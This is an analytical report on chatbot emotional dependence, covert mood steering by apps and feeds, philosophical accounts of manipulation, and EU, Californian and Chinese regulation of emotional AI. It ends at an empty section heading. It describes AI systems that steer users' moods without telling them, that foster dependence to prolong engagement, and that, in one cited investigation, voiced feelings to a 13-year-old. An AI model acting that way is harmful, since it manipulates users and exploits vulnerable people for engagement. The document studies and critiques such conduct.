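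Varadarajan and colleagues found a similar contrast in their survey. About a fifth of participants scored at or above the midpoint of a reliance scale. Reliance was higher among people whose chatbot had acted like a therapist, promised confidentiality or encouraged them to keep talking. People whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional help showed no such link. These correlations rely on people's memories, and a chatbot may suggest talking to a friend mainly to people who have mentioned one. But a designer could quite easily test both kinds of reply in a trial.

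### Attachment or addiction

Researchers at the University of British Columbia analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, or saw their work or studies suffer. These people seem to be dependent, though chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. The study can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because the researchers chose posts by people already worried about addiction.

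In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) argue that clinicians should treat intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling. They worry that it may destabilise people already vulnerable to psychosis. Critics reply that there is too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives, and that psychologists risk treating an ordinary habit as an illness. Defenders of the idea answer that people with a real problem suffer if nobody recognises it.

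Questionnaires about dependence on AI, many of them based on addiction scales, don't settle whether someone relies on it emotionally. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some may mix up emotional and functional dependence. An accountant who needs AI to finish a spreadsheet might get the same score as a widower who relies on it for comfort. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research on a feeling of "incompleteness" when people can't use AI. That feeling is closer to emotional dependence, but people can also have it when they lose a phone, so it doesn't necessarily mean they rely on AI for comfort.

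Kirk and colleagues think their results differ from addiction in two ways. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, whereas their warmest model put people off. Severe addiction also means carrying on despite harm, but they found no clear harm. They think the results are better described as displacement, meaning that the chatbot takes up time people could have spent sleeping, exercising or seeing friends.

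"Attachment" may be too strong a word as well. In developmental psychology, a child attached to a parent runs to them when frightened and, once calm, uses them as a secure base from which to explore. Missing the parent is only one part of attachment. The question about separation distress measures whether people miss the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether having one makes them braver elsewhere, such as with their managers.

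### Coping without the chatbot

No trial in this section reports a test of people's ability to regulate their own emotions. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use. Kirk and colleagues reported on mood, attachment and psychosocial health. They also measured "domain competency" in emotional and political matters before and after the month, but their main results don't include it.

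These trials show that a few minutes of conversation a day can make people somewhat more inclined to rely on a chatbot, but they didn't test whether people get worse at regulating their own emotions. Someone who wishes she could talk to the chatbot between sessions might be losing practice or confidence in calming herself, which could weaken that ability, or she might be as good at it as ever and simply enjoy the company.

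The four-week trial nearly offered a way to find out. When it ended, around 1,800 people who had talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month lost access on the same day, but the researchers took their last measurements in the final session, before any of the participants had spent an evening without access.

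## Consent to being steered, and when steering is manipulation

The people in these trials had agreed to take part in research, but most people whose moods an app steers have agreed to something much vaguer, or to nothing in particular. Consent matters because it can make an intrusion acceptable, as it does for surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reports that medical ethicists widely think manipulation makes consent invalid, though they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. This is a problem for mood steering because a company may be asking for consent from someone whose mood it is already changing.

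### What she would have to agree to

Suppose the woman who argued with her manager installs a music app that estimates her mood and picks songs to change it. Her consent means little unless she knows which signals the app uses. She might accept it counting skipped songs but object to it analysing her voice. She also needs to know what mood the app is designed to produce and who chose it. LUCID's formula, for example, can rouse a listener or calm her depending on weights that the company sets.

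The provider's financial interest matters too. If the company earns more when she listens for longer, she has a reason to be suspicious when the app suggests another half hour. She should also know about any foreseeable effect on how she copes later. This is the hardest item to disclose, because nobody has tested whether a year of such help leaves adults less able to calm themselves. The company could tell her that nobody has tested this, as medicine leaflets do, for instance, about use in pregnancy.

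To consent to an AI system steering her mood, a user needs to know the facts that might change her mind. She doesn't have to understand the algorithm, just as a patient can consent to an anaesthetic without knowing any pharmacology.

The table compares four ways in which she might come to be using the app.

| Arrangement | What she has agreed to | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the terms of service | Use of her data, in general terms she probably hasn't read | Nearly everything about her mood |
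| She picks a playlist labelled "calm" | A mood she chose herself, for tonight | The signals and the company's interest, if the playlist adapts to her |
| She sets a standing goal, such as calm on weeknights | A mood she chose in advance | Whether the goal still suits her on a particular night |
| The app steers her unasked | Nothing specific | Everything |

Facebook's researchers relied on the first arrangement in their 2014 experiment. The playlist involves much less paperwork, but the listener's consent is better because she knows roughly what slow music does, can hear it, and can turn it off. The label could still mislead her if the company filled the playlist with whatever songs kept people listening longest.

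A user can set a standing goal, such as staying calm, when she is thinking clearly, but the goal can go out of date. If she wants to stay angry until she confronts her manager on Friday, an app that calms her on Thursday is following her earlier instructions but working against what she wants now. The app could avoid this by asking before it acts on an old goal.

### Agreeing while upset

Suppose that on the night of an argument, an app asks a woman whether it may look after her mood from now on, and she taps yes. Her consent still counts for something although she is upset. People in pain consent to painkillers, and we would think it cruel to make them wait until the pain had gone. But she has agreed to this indefinitely, not just to an evening of music. A reasonable rule would be to treat her answer as consent for that night and ask about the rest later in the week.

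She is also easy to overlook because she is an employed adult with no diagnosis. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* points out that a crisis, isolation or a major life change can make almost anyone vulnerable, but most legal safeguards protect identifiable clinical or demographic groups.

A different problem arises when steering changes whether a person wants to stop. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned to personal conversations with a chatbot became keener to take personal problems to an AI. If a company asks such a person after six months whether she wants to continue, she may say yes partly because using the chatbot made her want to. That alone doesn't discredit her answer, since piano lessons also make people want to play the piano. It would help to know whether she would have accepted the change if she had been told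 about it beforehand, and whether she still approves of it once she learns how it came about.

She could also decide in advance when to stop. Many people seem to want this kind of protection from themselves. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set binding limits and were still using them through the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

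### Three accounts of manipulation

The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. A manipulator influences someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, while a rational persuader uses honest arguments that lead them to endorse a new belief. Slow piano music fits neither description well, because it contains no argument but a listener may fully understand what it is for. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ on cases like this.

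*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. "Covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. One of the paper's examples is a psychiatrist who advertises to people suspected of having depression, only at the times of day when they are likely to feel worst. The woman's app would be doing much the same if it offered her an annual subscription whenever it detected panic. According to the paper, manipulation undermines people's autonomy because it can lead them to pursue ends they haven't chosen, for reasons that aren't really theirs.

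Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice. On this view, manipulation need not be hidden. A news app that filled the woman's feed with stories of redundancies to make her more frightened than her situation warranted would be manipulating her even if she saw what it was doing. In 2025 Noggle extended the idea to any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgement. That could cover an app that nags her to watch one more episode when she knows she should be asleep.

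Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* starts from the influencer's attitude. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used reveals any reasons she has to do so. On this view, a politician who gives voters good reasons only because research shows that good reasons win votes is still manipulating them. Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) calls this attitude indifference and no longer requires a human intention. On that account, YouTube's "watch next" system is manipulative because its function is to hold people's attention, and showing them reasons to watch plays no part in how it selects videos.

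### Calming her without telling her

Now suppose the app detects that the woman is tense and, without telling her, replaces her usual playlist with slow piano music. Twenty minutes later she feels better. The three accounts lead to different conclusions about this case.

The influence is hidden, and Susser and colleagues think that even well-meant manipulation does harm. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all their life and finds one day that it is gone. The person would be glad but confused about why. Similarly, the woman might credit herself with calming down and overestimate how well she copes. But their definition of manipulation concerns decisions, and feeling calm isn't a decision. Strictly, the app manipulates her only if it uses the calm to steer a choice, such as whether to keep listening or write to her manager.

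On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether her fear suits her situation. If her manager was only having a bad day, the music brings her feelings closer to the ideal, and hiding it doesn't make it manipulation. If her job is at risk, the music takes away a fear she has good reason to feel. Philosophers disagree about whose judgement of her situation counts. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's, so a company that has never considered whether her fear is justified isn't trying to make her feelings less fitting. Others use an objective standard, by which the same company might be manipulating her without realising it.

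Klenk's definition covers feelings as well as actions, and the piano music counts as manipulative under it whether or not her fear is justified. The designers chose the music because it lowers arousal, not because it shows her a reason to be calm. A chatbot could give her a reason by pointing out that her manager snapped at everyone that day. But if the company sent that message only because it kept people chatting, Klenk would still call it manipulation.

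| What the app does | Susser and colleagues | Noggle (1996) | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly calms a fear that the company thinks is exaggerated | Only if the calm steers a decision | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
| Secretly calms a fear that the company thinks is justified | Only if the calm steers a decision | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Tells her what it is doing, then plays the same music | Not manipulation | Depends on whether the fear is justified, as before | Manipulation, unless the company chose its method to show her reasons |
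| Keeps her anxious as a by-product of maximising viewing time | Not manipulation if nobody intended it | Not manipulation if nobody intended it | Manipulation |

*Manipulation and the Affective Realm of Social Media* (Fischer, 2022) offers a fourth account, in which a manipulator makes a goal feel pleasant or unpleasant so that a person becomes more or less likely to pursue it. By this standard, calming her isn't manipulation in itself, but it would be if the company used the music to make confronting her manager seem less appealing.

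An advantage of Klenk's account is that it covers feeds that make people anxious even though nobody planned it. But it also covers much that seems innocent. Taken literally, it counts people who compile a calm playlist as manipulators, even if the listeners chose it, and also parents who distract a toddler. Klenk admits that the account could become too broad, but doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance with young children. So someone who accepts the account still has to decide whether a particular case of manipulation is wrong.

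According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. A designer can then ask more practical questions, such as whether the company read a user's pulse without permission or lied to her about what it was selling. But the company may have done neither. If secretly calming her is still wrong, then on Gibert's view she must have something like a right to know when someone is deliberately changing how she feels, and critics could ask whether we have independent grounds for believing in that right.

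### Whether telling her removes the wrong

Susser and colleagues think that merely notifying someone of hidden influence isn't enough to remedy it. She would have to understand who is influencing her, by what strategy and why. She would learn none of this from a banner reading "personalised for your wellbeing".

Klenk doubts that even full awareness would be enough, citing the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican on Twitter. She believes the algorithm favours posts that stir people up, and she knows the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her emotions. She still ends up resenting the media and the left. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a victim could end it just by noticing it. Victims would then be partly to blame for failing to notice, and governments would be tempted to educate users when they should be restraining companies.

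Susser and colleagues respond to cases of open manipulation by arguing that once we know about an influence, we can take it into account when we decide. This argument works better for decisions than for feelings. Even if Marianne decides not to share a post, she can't choose whether it annoys her. The woman's pulse may slow whether or not she knows why the app chose the piano.

Disclosure is most useful when it lets a listener refuse. A music app could display "You seem tense. Shall I play something slower?" and carry on with her usual songs if she says no. If she loses nothing by refusing, her yes is decent evidence of consent. Disclosure doesn't help much when the aim is bad. A video app could honestly tell users that its feed keeps them anxious because anxious people watch for longer, but the feed would still harm those who stayed because all their friends were there.

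We also don't know how much control such notices give people in practice. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. A company could tell a random half of its users what the app was doing and count how many switched it off.

### What she clicks on and what she wants to want

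Even an open and well-meaning system has to work out what a person wants, and most recommenders infer this from behaviour. Brown argues that relying on behaviour makes it harder for people to live authentically. Brown uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. For Brown, people are authentic partly to the extent that they act on desires they endorse on reflection.

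Suppose the woman watches twelve seconds of a video in which someone screams at their boss. She might enjoy such videos and want more of them. It might have caught her eye without her caring about it either way. She might think it a waste of time and prefer another kind of video, or she might have watched it because she hated it. Or perhaps her sister was talking to her and she wasn't watching at all. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for how platforms rank posts:

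value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − penalties

Each P is the probability that the user will respond in that way, and the penalties apply to fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. The formula includes some quality control, but it doesn't measure whether the user would endorse her wish to watch.

The argument shows that behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what people want on reflection, but not that it is useless. In the experiment with phone limits, people who could restrict themselves still kept 84 percent of their screen time. Some of that was surely habit, but a good deal may have been time they were happy to spend. The ambiguity is probably worse for moods. On the anniversary of her mother's death, the woman might play a song that makes her cry, stop it halfway and be glad she played it. A system that treats unfinished songs as unwanted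 would learn to keep that song away from her.

Brown's main remedy is to ask people what they want, through surveys or recommenders they can talk to. The Twitter experiment described earlier gives this some support, since a timeline built from what people said they wanted made them happier and less angry than the platform's own did. But many users ignore the controls they already have.

Recommenders can also help people understand themselves, which Brown treats as another part of authenticity. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. A week of sad songs from a music app could prompt someone to ask whether she is low, but she might be wrong about why she is getting them. In an example Brown invented, a progressive Muslim woman sees a lot of conservative religious content and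 concludes that she must behave like a conservative, when the recommendations mostly reflect where she lives. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what makes two users "similar".

### The last word on a feeling

Brown discusses the philosopher Casey Doyle's argument about an Amazon wristband that estimated its wearer's emotions from tone of voice. Doyle thinks something has gone wrong if a person says "I'm angry" merely because of the band's reading. Brown agrees about that case but sees no harm in treating the reading as a question to think about.

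Kim (2026), in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, responds to a similar concern by proposing a right to affective sovereignty, the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. Kim had met a job applicant whose automated rejection included a low score for "enthusiasm". The applicant said she had been nervous and that restraint is a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

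Kim builds the right into what a system tries to minimise:

total cost = prediction error + cost of overriding the user + penalty for manipulation

The second term penalizes contradicting what a person says she feels. When the system is uncertain, the option with the lowest penalty is to make no claim and ask her. In simulations, this design and a set of rules about what the system may do cut the rate at which it contradicted users from 32.4 to 14.1 percent. The rate at which it repeated an error after being corrected fell from 36.4 to 13.2 percent.

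The system also left about 70 percent of decisions to the user. Kim regards this as respect, but it makes the other figures less impressive, because a system that never labelled a feeling would never contradict anyone. Real users might tire of so many questions and tap any option to dismiss them. Kim has planned a study with 48 people to test the design.

The contradiction rate could also fall for a bad reason, if users simply came to accept the app's labels. A right to interpret a feeling also doesn't settle who may change it. An app could accept the woman's word that she is angry and then calm her down against her wishes. Kim's penalty for manipulation is meant to deal with this, but a designer would first have to choose an account of manipulation, and the accounts above differ on whether her piano music is manipulation.

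### Feeds, friends and film-makers

Some influence on people's moods is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse every deliberate attempt to steer them. Defenders of mood steering can point out that some video has to come first in a feed, and whichever it is will affect how people feel, so a company might as well choose one that helps. People defend nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with this defense using the example of a man on a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. He uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door, so that the rival will be late for the interview.

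This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deliberate influence is always acceptable because some influence is inevitable. But the man did wrong because of what he was trying to do. If he had shifted his weight to avoid crushing a child, nobody would object. Similarly, a company that knows one order of posts makes people miserable has a reason to choose another, and it can't escape responsibility by calling the first order neutral. The neutrality objection is therefore a good argument against a ban on considering people's moods at all, but it doesn't justify a company choosing their moods for its own benefit or keeping quiet about doing so.

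Friends and film-makers also shape moods, often without asking. The encyclopedia treats playing on the emotions in drama as a case where manipulation may not be wrong at all. Someone who buys a ticket for a horror film expects to be frightened, and the film ends after two hours. The director can't monitor a viewer's pulse and recut the film to keep her watching. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. A friend who tells the woman a silly story to cheer her up is doing what friends do, but she could fairly complain if he told it to make her forget the money he owed her. An app may sometimes deserve the same latitude as a friend, but its users have had less chance to work out the terms with it.

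Refusing to help can also be worse than helping without permission. *Don't go reading my emotions* describes the view that emotion-reading AI can help people recognise and regulate their feelings, though others see risks in it. For a man having a panic attack, an app that slows his breathing first and explains itself afterwards seems better than one that asks for consent first. Noggle's encyclopedia entry discusses a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing, although finding an honest way would have been better. Babu, Joseph and colleagues (2025) write in *Emotional AI and the Rise of Pseudo-Intimacy* that the isolated and grieving people whom emotional AI may help most are also at the greatest risk of withdrawing from human company.

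Emergencies like these justify acting before asking, but responding to them is a small part of what music apps and feeds do. On an ordinary evening, the app can ask the woman before helping her.

### Weakening a skill with permission

Suppose the company told the woman everything on the list, she agreed on a quiet Sunday, and two years later she feels fine but can't settle herself without the app. Would the company have wronged her? The question matters even though researchers haven't shown that this happens to adults, and Babu and colleagues describe the long-term harms they fear as testable predictions.

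Someone who stops speaking Italian may regret it, but nobody has wronged her. Likewise, if the woman using the app knew the risk and preferred the easier evenings, the choice was hers. But losing the ability to regulate her emotions, unlike losing Italian, could make it harder for her to withdraw the consent that permitted the loss. Susser and colleagues include emotional competencies among the things a person needs to think through her choices and act on them. If she can't bear an hour of dread without the app, she will find it harder to cancel her subscription when the price doubles. Her feeling fine is poor evidence that this hasn't happened, because the app helps produce that feeling.

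That makes erosion a separate matter from manipulation, but whether it wrongs her depends on what the company knew and did. If the company warned her honestly and made leaving easy, she has suffered a loss without being wronged. If it had evidence of the risk and hid it, her consent never covered the loss. If it designed the app to make people less able to cope because such people don't cancel, mentioning this in the terms wouldn't excuse the design. More likely, the company never checked, which is a lesser fault but becomes harder to excuse as the number of users grows.

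The weakening could also come from something users like. Kim's *When Good Design Becomes the Problem* discusses a Stanford study in which 36.3 percent of companion chatbots' messages restated the user's own words in a more polished form. Earlier research suggests that searching for the right word for a feeling helps to regulate it. Kim suspects that a chatbot can cut this search short by supplying the words, even accurate ones. Therapists also summarise what people say, but then they wait. Nobody has measured the effect, and it may be trivial. If it is real, the woman could lose practice without anyone hiding anything from her, contradicting her or making her feel something unsuitable.

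She would have no reason to object to any one of those messages. The Centre for Future Generations argues that harm from AI systems often builds up across many interactions, none of which causes it alone. Consent given one conversation at a time would miss a loss of this kind. The company could instead ask her to renew her consent every few months, after a week with the steering switched off, so that she had recent experience of coping without it.

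## What the law requires of systems that read or steer emotions

A company that steers moods faces different rules in the European Union, California and China. Three versions of the woman's evening show what those rules cover. In the first, a music app lifts her mood at her request. In the second, a video feed infers that she is sad and serves clips that keep sad people watching. In the third, a general chatbot ends up consoling her after she asks for help with an email to her manager.

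### The EU ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is illegal only if it meets all of the following conditions. It must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must be intended to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead the person to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

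Of the three cases, the feed comes closest. It hides why it chose the clips, and it may keep her watching when she would otherwise have gone to bed. The company can't defend itself by saying it only wanted viewing time, because a distorting effect is enough. But an hour of lost sleep isn't significant harm. A regulator would need something like a lasting decline in her mental health, and evidence that the feed was likely to cause it. Under the Act's recitals, harm can accumulate, so months of such evenings could count. Proving such harm would be hard, since most of the experiments on feeds found small average effects.

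Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but only if significant harm is likely. The list does not include emotional states, such as distress after an argument at work.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They don't bind the courts, but they include an example much like the music app, a platform that infers listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers this unlikely to cause significant harm, and says the same of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. An app that secretly calmed the woman with piano music would therefore probably be legal under this ban. The Commission is more concerned about companion apps that can cause serious psychological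 harm by making people emotionally dependent, which are very different from a chatbot that consoles someone while she writes an email.

### Reading emotions

The AI Act treats reading emotions separately from changing them. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. According to the Commission's guidelines, the rhythm of a user's typing is biometric data but the meaning of the words is not. The definition therefore covers an app that infers a user's mood from keystrokes, but not a chatbot that responds to "I'm terrified of losing my job", even though that sentence reveals far more about how the user feels.

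Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't use software to detect anger in an employee's voice, though the employee can install an app at home that does the same thing.

Where emotion recognition is allowed, Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use it to tell the people exposed to it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The notice doesn't have to explain which mood the system aims for or how the company profits from it, so it can leave out much of what people would need to know to give meaningful consent. A company probably wouldn't have to give notice if its feed inferred sadness from viewing times and skipped clips, because that data is unlikely to count as biometric.

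The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay does not affect the bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work, which were already in force.

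### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It doesn't cover the music app or the feed because they don't converse.

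A general chatbot that consoles people seems to fit the definition, but a company could argue that its chatbot is a productivity tool. Shi and colleagues call the definition reasonably broad and want the law to state clearly that it covers systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including by referring people at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they made these crisis referrals. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per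 violation, whichever is greater.

These rules do little for the woman, who is an adult and not suicidal. The chatbot could console her every night for a year without breaking any of them. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to encourage use, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

### China's rules on human-like AI

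China's rules apply to AI services offered to the public in China that simulate a human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the rules on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*), and they took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, 2026, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*).

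The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services include steps against addiction and protections for minors and elderly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Article 10 requires providers to have certain capabilities, and Digital Policy Alert classes this as a design requirement.

The Cyberspace Administration's December 2025 draft was unusually explicit about dependence. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. It would also have required services to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and barred providers from designing them to be addictive or to replace human contact. The agencies revised the text before issuing it, so the draft shows how strict they were willing to be but is not the current law.

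Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares that draft with the laws of California and New York. Xin reads the American laws as letting people decide how close they want to be to an AI and intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach, in Xin's view, assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. The contrast is useful but incomplete, since California's law also includes break reminders for minors. The Chinese approach would protect the woman from more harms, but it would also give the provider, and perhaps the state, more say over which of her attachments are healthy.

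The chatbot in her third evening is a borderline case. Consoling her once, in the middle of an email, is hardly sustained emotional interaction, but doing it every night might be. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for concepts that need clearer definitions and for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. They want the rules to cover a person's mental state too. That would help the woman, who is neither a child nor elderly, but the provider would first have to find out her mental state.

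### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, is still a proposal. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and allow fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

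The proposed Digital Fairness Act matters most for feeds. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). Services would have to let people turn off these features if they designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that they would (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). If compulsive use was foreseeable, a company could not excuse its feed by saying it had not meant to exploit sadness.

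A leaked draft applied the same rule to AI that simulates a relationship to prolong use, according to Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026). If the chatbot consoled the woman and then told her it would miss her, she could switch off the talk of missing her. It is less clear whether the rule would cover ordinary sympathy.

The Commission considered having such features off by default and rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves. The objection is a good one, because somebody who is tired and upset is unlikely to go looking for a setting. In the Commission's consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in, though respondents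 chose to take part, so this isn't a measure of public opinion.

Two other changes would make it easier to challenge the feed. Article 10 would ban any online interface likely to manipulate people, without requiring proof of significant harm. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A company that manipulated the woman into watching for another hour could therefore break the law even if it sold her nothing.

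A person could also be vulnerable because of her circumstances rather than her age or a disability, but only if they were grave enough to impair her judgement. A bereavement might qualify, but an argument with a manager probably wouldn't. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The proposal omits that ban, but does prohibit adverts targeted using especially sensitive data, such as health data. It is debatable whether an app's guess that someone is anxious counts as health data.

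On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law for children, the EU KIDS Act. It would require providers of AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). The duty would also cover general chatbots. It might affect replies like those described in *KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, 2026). In a German consumer organisation's investigation, ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI told a 13-year-old that they were sad to read something and that they were really happy to help.

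| Law | Music app lifts her mood on request | Feed uses her sadness to prolong viewing | General chatbot consoles her |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legal; must tell her if it reads her pulse, voice or typing rhythm | Banned only if it distorts her decisions and significant harm is likely | Must make clear that it is AI; banned only on the same conditions as the feed |
| California's SB 243 | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered; needs a suicide protocol |
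| China's rules | Not covered, unless it imitates a person | Not covered, unless it imitates a person | Covered if the emotional interaction is sustained |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Little effect, unless it encourages compulsive use | Off switch; perhaps banned as manipulative | Perhaps an off switch for relationship features |

### One conversation or many months

An inspector could check many of these duties in an afternoon by seeing whether a chatbot discloses that it is AI, mentioning suicide to see whether it offers a helpline, and looking for the off switch. These checks would not show whether someone has stopped calling her sister since she started using the chatbot. Even California's three-hour reminder concerns a single long session.

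A few rules reach further. The AI Act's ban can cover accumulated harm, and the KIDS Act would make providers consider dependence in advance. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services create serious risks to people's mental wellbeing, and to reduce those risks. In February 2026, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. But a platform can assess risks to wellbeing without checking whether its users still cope well on their own.

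Shi and colleagues want regulators to look at how people's habits change over months, since confiding in a chatbot seems to make people more eager to do it again. They propose that companies warn new users that the chatbot may change whom they turn to for support, and notify them when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. Chatbots would sometimes suggest sharing the problem with a friend, relative or professional. Companies would stop tying emotional support to measures of engagement, such as time spent and return visits. Major platforms would publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support is linked to loneliness or less human contact.

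Some of this raises a serious privacy problem. To notify the woman that a conversation has become emotional, the company has to analyse every conversation for emotion, including requests for help with a spreadsheet. To follow changes over months, somebody has to keep records, which is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' wish to limit what chatbots remember. A company could keep a count of emotional conversations and delete their contents. But even a count could embarrass someone if it leaked, and an insurer might want it.

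The notices would also often be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of the roughly 3 percent of conversations that involve emotional support, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, it would flag

0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 970 = 28.5 + 48.5 = 77

and about 63 percent of those notices would be mistaken. People would soon learn to dismiss them. The warning for new users needs no detector, so it would be a better place to start, although people may ignore that too.

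The cost of audits would burden a small company more than it would OpenAI. Shi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by limiting audits to major platforms. Separating emotional support from engagement could cost companies more, since they earn money from people who come back, but that is the purpose of the proposal. For comparison, Eastmoney reports that the Commission estimates the Digital Fairness Act would cost businesses €678 million a year and save consumers €13.7 billion. The savings include the value of people's lost time, which depends heavily on how much of their scrolling they regret. Nobody has published a similar estimate for Shi and colleagues' proposals.

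The hardest problem is proving harm. The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the Digital Fairness Act on the grounds that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It asks whether books and television would be addictive by the same definition. Consumer law can restrict a practice that wastes people's time even if nobody is ill, so the lack of a diagnosis doesn't settle the question. But the objection has more force against a law about dependence, because a regulator would have to say what the harm is, and a growing preference for confiding in AI isn't necessarily harmful.

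The proposed audits would find only correlations. A regulator could instead require large companies to run randomised trials before releasing features such as long-term memory or a warmer personality. Trials would cost more than comparing records, but the regulator could tell whether a feature had changed people or had only attracted people who were already lonely.

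## How to test what people can do without the system

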